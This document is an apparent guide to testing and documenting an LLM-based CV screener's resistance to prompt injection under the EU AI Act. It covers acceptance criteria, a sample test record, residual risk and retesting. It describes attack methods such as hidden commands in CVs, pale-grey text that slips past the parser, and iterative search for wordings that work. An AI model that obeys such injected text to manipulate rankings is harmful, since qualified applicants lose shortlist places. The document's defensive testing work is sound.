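A provider cannot show a rate of at most 1 in 200 with only 200 attempts, because one success in 200 is compatible with a true rate of about 2.35%.

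### Why the figures do not bound an attacker who learns

Real attempts are not independent. The 2,000 runs in the earlier test of scenario C reused only 200 files, three of which produced most of the successes, so the runs provide much less information than 2,000 independent attacks would.

Repeated attempts can be less dangerous than the formula predicts if their outcomes are not independent. VentureBeat reported that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 10 of them would produce at least one success in about 86% of cases. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, presumably because some cases were much harder to attack than others.

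An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can do far better than the formula suggests. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a hidden command, of which 10 always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1%. An applicant who tries different wordings at random, and can see the results, needs about 91 attempts on average to find one that works. She can then reuse that wording and succeed every time, as can anyone she shares it with.

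The 1% bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. A larger sample does not solve this problem, because nobody can draw a random sample of the attacks that people will invent next year. For an attacker who learns, the provider can report only how long skilled testers searched, what they knew and what they found. If two testers find nothing in a week, that is useful evidence, but the provider cannot convert it into a percentage.

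### An acceptance criterion for scenario C

An acceptance criterion is a pass mark set before the test. It should specify the scenario, the attacker's effort, the metric, the threshold, the sample size and the consequence of failure. Scenario C needs two criteria, because an applicant who copies a trick and a business that develops one pose different risks. The figures below are invented.

| | Applicant who copies a trick | Business that sells one |
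|---|---|---|
| **Scenario** | Unqualified applicant adds a command to her CV to reach the top 20 | Same aim and route, but many applicants use the text |
| **Effort** | Ten minutes and one upload, without seeing the score | Two skilled testers for five days each, who know the defences and see scores |
| **Metric** | Share of manipulated files that reach the top 20 | Number of texts that put at least 5 of 10 new unqualified CVs in the top 20 |
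| **Threshold** | At most 0.5%, with 95% confidence | None |
| **Sample size** | 600 files, no success allowed | Every promising text, each on 10 CVs not used in the search |
| **Consequence of failure** | No release until a repaired version passes with 600 new files | No release unless a restricted version passes a new test |

Each of the 600 files combines a different CV with a text drawn at random from a large collection of commands found online. The result therefore applies to applicants who copy such texts, but not to those who write better ones. The tester uses only CVs that never reached the top 20 in 20 ordinary scorings, so that a CV that gets there by chance is rarely mistaken for a successful attack.

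The 0.5% limit is based on the estimated harm of about 10 lost places a year at the present rate of cheating. The provider should record that reasoning with the limit, since the limit would be too high if hidden commands became common. The system with 30 successes in 2,000 runs would almost certainly fail the first criterion, and its three reliable files suggest it would fail the second.

The first criterion can also fail good systems. A system with a true attack success rate of 0.25%, half the limit, has about a 78% chance of at least one successful attack in 600 attempts, and would then fail. A larger sample that allows a few successes makes wrongful failures less likely, provided the provider fixes the permitted number beforehand.

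Repeated testing raises the chance of passing a system that should fail. A system exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The plan should limit the number of retests or require a larger sample each time. Each retest also needs files with new texts, because a developer who has seen the old texts can block them without fixing the weakness.

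### Accuracy and wrongful rejection

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and cybersecurity, but hardening a model often makes it less accurate. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must justify and document the balance it chooses. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so customers can see part of the effect of the extra security.

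In an invented example, the provider can keep its current model or use one trained to resist injected commands.

| | Current model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants wrongly left out of the top 20 in an ordinary vacancy | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Additional places lost if ten applicants use the most effective text | 9 | 1 |

If attacks stay rare, the hardened model harms more people than the current one, because it makes extra errors in every vacancy. If a good trick spreads, the hardened model saves eight places in each affected vacancy, so it is better once the trick reaches more than about 1 vacancy in 16 (0.5 divided by 8). A provider that used the average success rate of 1.5% would estimate a loss of only 0.15 places from ten attempts with the current model, and would wrongly conclude that hardening is never worthwhile.

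Filters involve a similar trade-off. *Lost in Vagueness* contrasts a filter that keeps harmful videos away from children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter may reasonably block some harmless videos, and a shop may tolerate false alerts to catch most thieves. Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the person concerned, and being stopped by a guard is not a small matter.

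Suppose a filter for the CV system catches 90% of CVs with hidden commands and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest ones. If 100 out of 100,000 CVs contain hidden commands, the filter flags 90 of those and about 500 honest CVs. If the system rejected every flagged CV, it would turn away about 500 honest applicants to stop 90 attacks, most of which would have failed anyway. The filter is quite useful if a person reviews the flagged CVs. The acceptance criterion therefore also needs to limit how many honest applicants are rejected or seriously delayed, both overall and in each group.

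### Is the remaining risk acceptable?

Passing each test is not enough, because Article 9(5) requires the provider to judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk acceptable. If each of five scenarios causes at most 10 applicants a year to lose their places on a shortlist, the total could be 50. Some harms cannot be added up this way, because losing a place on a shortlist and having an employer find out that one is looking for another job cannot be measured in the same unit.

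How far cost may enter into this judgment is debatable. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The final Act adopted the Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible", but not its requirement that the remaining risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), nevertheless interprets Article 9(5) as a form of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a provider may stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

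This goes somewhat beyond the wording, since a measure can be technically feasible and prohibitively expensive. But without some such limit, no provider could finish, because there is always another filter to add. A provider that rejects a measure because of its cost should state the cost and the remaining risk, so that an inspector can disagree.

The draft risk-management standard defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", but the provider judges what is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that engineers or standards committees can legitimately decide how much risk to other people's rights is acceptable, and they want regulators and affected groups involved. The draft standard describes consultation as useful for setting the criteria. Before it sets the limit, the CV provider could show its estimate of 10 lost places a year to trade unions and organisations for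 jobseekers, which might care more about who loses the places than about the total.

### When no defence meets the threshold

The provider may well find that nothing it tries against prompt injection meets the second criterion. It should not raise the threshold to match the result. If it has found a real mistake in its estimate of harm, it can correct the estimate, record why, and run a new test. Otherwise it has to change the product or how people use it.

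The provider can narrow the intended use. For example, it could offer the screener only for vacancies with so few applicants that a recruiter reads every CV, and use the score only to suggest a reading order. Stating these limits in the instructions is not enough if customers will predictably ignore them, because the provider also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The software could enforce the limit on applicants by refusing to rank more than 50.

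Human review can reduce the harm without making the model more resistant. As *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* notes, an incident need not become serious if people ignore the output or prevent its effect. If reviewers catch 80% of manipulated CVs on the shortlist, an attack that used to work 90% of the time works about 18% of the time. The provider has to measure that 80% under the recruiters' normal workload. The software must also give each freed place to the next applicant, or the person who was pushed down to 21st will still be left off the shortlist.

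Restricting access works best when it removes the attack route. Applicants could fill in a form with fixed fields instead of uploading a PDF, which would prevent most hidden-text tricks but not commands typed into a field. A limit of one upload per vacancy does not stop a business from developing its attack text elsewhere. After any such change, the provider repeats the test on the restricted version.

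If the risk is still unacceptable, the provider may not release the system. Teichmann reaches the same conclusion for cases where even state-of-the-art measures fail. Warning employers is not enough, because Article 9(5) requires providers to make the risk acceptable as well as inform customers. The CV provider could still sell the parser as a searchable database of applications, which has no score to manipulate.

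## How are the tests documented, and who examines them?

Once a provider has judged the remaining risk acceptable, it needs records that let someone else check that judgment. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, so good test results are of little use if the provider cannot produce the reports.

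### What the file must contain

Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text gives its current wording. Point 2(g) requires the provider to describe its test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements, including cybersecurity. The documentation must also include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

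Point 2(h) reads in full "cybersecurity measures put in place". A list of filters and login rules would fit that wording but would not demonstrate compliance, so the list should cite the test that supports each measure.

Other points of Annex IV that affect attack tests require the provider to explain why its metrics suit the system, describe its risk management, and record any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements. If the CV provider chose the hardened model, which wrongly leaves out a slightly larger number of qualified applicants in an ordinary vacancy, it would give its reasons in the record of trade-offs.

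The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has a clause on documentation. Its headings, according to CEN-CENELEC's contents list, are relevant circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and testing, and instructions for use. A provider could organise its security file under these headings now, although the draft may still change.

Smaller companies may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified way, but they have the same duty to test. The Digital Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. A company that chooses the option must use a form drawn up by the Commission, and notified bodies must accept it. Article 11 sets no deadline for the form, and the July 2026 text still states that the Commission "shall establish" it. A small provider should therefore check that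 the form exists before relying on it.

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. For a CV screener launched on 2 December 2027, that means until December 2037. By then, the supplier will probably have withdrawn the language model, and nobody will be able to repeat the tests. The file therefore needs enough raw results for a reader to check the conclusions without rerunning the tests. The long retention period is also a good reason to test with invented CVs, because a provider would struggle to justify keeping real applicants' data for that long. Logs from ordinary use have a separate minimum retention period of six months.

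### What customers are told

Employers who buy the screener do not normally see the technical documentation. They get the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that employers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels.

The level of security measured in tests can differ from the level to expect in use, because attackers will try things that the testers did not. A single figure such as "99.5% secure" would be misleading. The CV provider could instead write: "In September 2027, none of 600 unqualified CVs containing commands copied from the internet reached the shortlist. This result does not cover commands written specially for this product, or text that reaches the scoring service without passing through the parser."

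Unless the system is used for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, the provider also has to submit the instructions to the EU's database of high-risk systems, which is largely public. Applicants who want to cheat can therefore read the instructions too.

### A complete record for scenario C

The test record below covers an applicant who copies a hidden command from the internet. All the details are invented. The configuration entry follows the draft standard's definition, which covers parameters, system prompts and other settings that affect how the model behaves.

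| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | C-01, version 2 |
| Risk addressed | R-07: a hidden command lifts an unqualified applicant into the top 20, and a qualified one loses a place |
| Controls tested | K-12, removal of invisible text; K-13, comparison of the extracted text with the visible page |
| Legal requirement | Article 15(5), evasion and model flaws |
| Versions | Screener 3.2.0 (full hash in the log), parser 2.7, language model of 14 May 2027, scoring instructions 14 |
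| Configuration | Settings as sold: temperature 0.2, one request per CV, both controls on |
| Attacker | Knows that a language model reads CVs; copies a command; spends ten minutes; uploads once; never sees the score |
| Acceptance criterion | Fixed on 16 August 2027. Success rate of at most 0.5% with 95% confidence, so no success in 600 files. At most 1% of honest CVs held for review, and at most 2% in any group |
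| Method | 600 CVs that lack a required qualification and never reached the top 20 in 20 ordinary scorings. Each contains a command drawn at random from collection W-5. Testers upload them through the public page and read the ranks from the database |
| Attempts | 600 files, 6–8 September 2027. Nine uploads timed out, and testers repeated them |
| Results | Four files reached the top 20 (0.67%, with an upper bound of about 1.5%). The system held 6 of 2,000 honest CVs. **Fail** |
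| Cause of failures | All four commands were in very pale grey. The parser's colour rule let them through, and the page comparison treated them as visible because its OCR software could read them |
| Fix | Parser 2.8 removes text with too little contrast for a person to read. New build: screener 3.2.1 |
| Retest | 600 new CVs with new commands, 27–29 September 2027. No success (upper bound 0.5%). None of the four earlier files succeeded. The system held 11 of 2,000 honest CVs, and at most 1.5% in any group. **Pass** |
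| Remaining risk | Up to 10 lost places a year, assuming 2,000 attempts. Does not cover specially written commands (see C-02) |
| Next test | After any change to the parser, model or scoring instructions, and by 1 March 2028 at the latest, with newly collected commands |
| Sign-off | Test leader, 30 September 2027. Head of product security, who accepts the remaining risk, 1 October 2027. Release also requires a pass in C-02 |

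The reference numbers make it possible to trace the evidence in both directions. A reader who starts from risk R-07 can find the controls that reduce it and the tests of those controls. Two years later, an engineer who wants to change the parser can search for K-12 and find every test to repeat.

The table summarises a log, which should have a row for every attack upload, including those that timed out. Each row should give the file's hash, the time, the text that reached the model, the score and the rank. A reader can then recount the four successes and check that the nine repeated uploads had timed out without succeeding.

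Annex IV does not specify who the "responsible persons" are. It makes sense for two people to sign, one to confirm that the test was run properly and one to accept the remaining risk, because these are different responsibilities. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date should not be the only one to sign.

### Failed tests and open vulnerabilities

Annex IV requires "all test reports", so the failed run in early September belongs in the file. Leaving it out would also make the later pass look like stronger evidence than it is, because each retest gives a weak system another chance to pass by luck.

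A provider can rightly declare a failed test invalid if, for example, the testers installed the wrong build. But providers may be tempted to look for faults only in the tests they failed, and they will almost always find some. Before testing starts, the plan should list the acceptable reasons for discarding a run, and the file should keep the discarded results.

A detailed record of successful attacks would also help an attacker. The main report can describe the technique, the conditions and the number of successes, and leave the exact commands and files to an encrypted annex that few people can open. The report should list the hash of each file in the annex so that an inspector can confirm that nobody has replaced any. The provider must also ensure that someone can still decrypt the annex in ten years. Authorities that obtain the documentation must keep it confidential (Article 21(3)), so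 the provider has little excuse for withholding the annex from them.

Each unfixed vulnerability needs its own entry giving the date of discovery, the people who know about it, the temporary protection, the repair deadline and the person responsible. If the vulnerability affects the expected level of security, the instructions for use must mention it, but they can concentrate on what customers should do. For example, employers need to be told to read every shortlisted CV in full until version 3.3, but not the exact shade of grey that gets past the parser, which would mainly help cheats.

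If the provider has reason to think that a system already on sale no longer complies, Article 20 requires immediate corrective action. The provider must repair, withdraw, disable or recall the system, depending on the case, and inform distributors and, where applicable, the employers who use it.

### Components bought from others

The CV provider does not control its language model, so parts of the file depend on the supplier. For security tests, the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between them should cover at least these matters:

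- permission to attack the model, which the supplier's ordinary terms may forbid
- a fixed model version that stays available until the tests are finished
- enough queries for thousands of runs, and access to word probabilities if the tests need them
- the supplier's own list of known weaknesses
- notice before the supplier changes or withdraws the model.

Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components do not have to make an agreement with the provider, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The volunteers behind a free PDF parser, for example, need not sign anything, but the provider can read and test their code. A company that publishes a general-purpose model for anyone to download is not exempt, though it is unclear how a small provider would persuade such a company to sign an agreement. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for some of these contracts.

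A different rule applies if a company turns someone else's product into a high-risk system. For example, if a software firm buys a tool for ranking business documents and adapts it to rank job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original maker must give the firm sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted technical access, including for testing. The original maker doesn't have these duties if it has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of sale may be enough, so the firm should read them before it buys.

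If a supplier refuses access that a test needs, the provider should record the refusal, the test it could not run and the weaker test it ran instead.

### Who reads the file?

For recruitment systems, the provider is the first to check the documentation against the Act's requirements, as part of internal control. An importer must check that the documentation exists, and so must the EU representative that a provider from outside the EU has to appoint, but neither has to judge the quality of the tests.

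A national authority can demand the documentation with a reasoned request, and can also ask for logs that the provider controls. Authorities that protect fundamental rights may also obtain the documentation. Under recital 36 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which should answer without undue delay. An equality body investigating a CV screener might learn from the documentation that false marks could favour one group.

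Notified bodies, which mainly matter for biometric systems and some regulated products, have much stronger powers. Annex VII sets them out:

1. **Data (point 4.3).** The body examines the documentation and gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as its work requires.
2. **More evidence (point 4.4).** It may require further evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.
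3. **The model (point 4.5).** It may obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons.

Suppose a face-recognition company has tested its system against a single pattern printed on glasses. The notified body can demand tests with more patterns. But the notified body would need the model's parameters to design the most effective pattern with gradients, and the Act allows access to them only as a last resort. The company can avoid much of the delay by running the gradient test itself and including the log in its documentation.

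If the system does not comply, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. A certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products under Annex I. While the certificate is valid, the body carries out periodic audits, which may include new tests. National authorities will designate each body to assess only particular types of AI system and technology.

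### Does self-assessment reward weak tests?

The objection to internal control is mainly about incentives. The provider decides how thoroughly to test, and a thorough test costs more than a superficial one and is more likely to find a flaw that delays the launch. Customers are unlikely to correct the problem, because an employer cannot easily see that a shortlist includes someone who cheated, and the applicant who just missed the shortlist will probably never know either.

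Defenders of self-assessment can point to inspections and fines. Article 99 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. Misleading answers to an authority can also lead to fines. Signed and dated reports help an inspector because they show what the provider knew and when.

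How well this works depends on how likely superficial testing is to be caught. As a hypothetical example, if thorough testing costs €150,000 more than superficial testing and the likely fine is €1 million, superficial testing is cheaper unless the chance of a fine exceeds 15%. Inspections seem unlikely to be that frequent at first, since the European Union postponed the high-risk rules partly because national authorities were not ready.

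Cost and capacity are better arguments for self-assessment. Sending every recruitment, education and credit-scoring system to a notified body would be expensive, and there may not be enough qualified bodies. Providers would also have to return for a new assessment after each substantial modification. Notified bodies also have conflicts of interest, because the provider usually chooses the body, which gives the body a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness. Annex VII limits one abuse of this choice by requiring the provider to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body.

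The objection seems right about attack tests in recruitment, where the harm is hard to see and a weak test is easy to pass. But this does not mean every system needs the full Annex VII procedure. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend that procedure "or parts thereof" to uses that providers now assess themselves, after considering how effective internal control is and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It could require only an outside review of the attack tests. Until then, a provider can answer much of the objection by paying independent testers to choose the attacks and sign the report.

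### Turning the Act into a list of checks

Assessors may also disagree about what an adequate test is. Buscemi and colleagues warn that different organisations and countries may verify the same legal duty in materially different ways. To reduce this risk, they divide the Act's demands into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. They label each activity as a control, which checks a process or document, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. They also assign each activity to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

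Of the activities, 53 are labelled as controls and only 13 as tests. Red teaming is the only activity under "Robustness to Attacks", and the list has no separate test for poisoning, membership inference or prompt injection. An assessor could check off every activity without learning whether an applicant can manipulate a score.

Buscemi and colleagues applied the list to a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. The red-teaming entry describes testers using synthetic attacks, including manipulated clock-synchronisation messages, but gives no number of attempts, success rate or pass mark. Some of the other entries describe finished work, while others are instructions, such as making sure that the system has a fallback mode. A conformity file has to separate the two, because an instruction doesn't show that the work was done.

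The study describes an ongoing project, and its list is not meant to be exhaustive. The list works well as an index for checking that the file covers every part of the Act. The headings in clause 11 of the draft cybersecurity standard cover the attack tests more completely.

### When must the provider test again?

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that AI systems change often. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial modifications and therefore require a new conformity assessment. Until those guidelines appear, the provider has to use the Act's definition of a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

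The table applies this definition to the CV system. The classifications are a reading of the Act, not official guidance.

| Event | Probable legal effect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the language model | Substantial modification | All attack tests |
| The provider retrains the model within limits set out in the file | None, if the file describes the change in advance | Those that the file prescribes, especially for scenarios B to E |
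| The provider adds employees' appraisals to the training data | Substantial if it affects compliance, which is likely | Poisoning, leakage and accuracy, then any others affected |
| The provider repairs a fault in the parser | Usually none | Scenarios A and C |
| The provider starts selling the screener for choosing staff to promote | New intended purpose, so a new assessment | All, after a new analysis of attackers and harm |
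| Someone publishes a new attack | No modification | The new attack and variants of it |

The retraining every few months is the most important case. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that "continues to learn" are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. It is debatable whether a model that the provider retrains twice a year continues to learn in this sense, but this may not matter much, because the general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes the provider planned in the initial assessment.

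Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and the technical solutions that keep the system compliant, so a sentence such as "we may update the model at any time" would not be enough. It also requires signed test reports. The CV provider could specify the training method, the type and maximum number of marks, and the tests that each new model must pass before release. The provider must also mention the planned changes in the instructions for use. If a retrained model fails one of the tests, the provider keeps the old one.

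Ten parser repairs may each be harmless but together produce a parser that nobody has tested as a whole. The provider should compare each release with the last version it fully assessed, as well as the previous one. A rented model may also change without notice. Scoring the same 50 CVs every night, including some with known attacks, would reveal many such changes by the next morning.

If a notified body has issued a certificate, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

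A new attack does not alter the system, so it does not trigger a new conformity assessment. But the Act requires risk management throughout the system's life, and a newly published attack can invalidate an earlier test result. The provider therefore needs someone to watch for new attacks and a deadline for testing the system against each one. These arrangements belong in the post-market monitoring plan, which is also part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance on that plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the CV screener has to comply.
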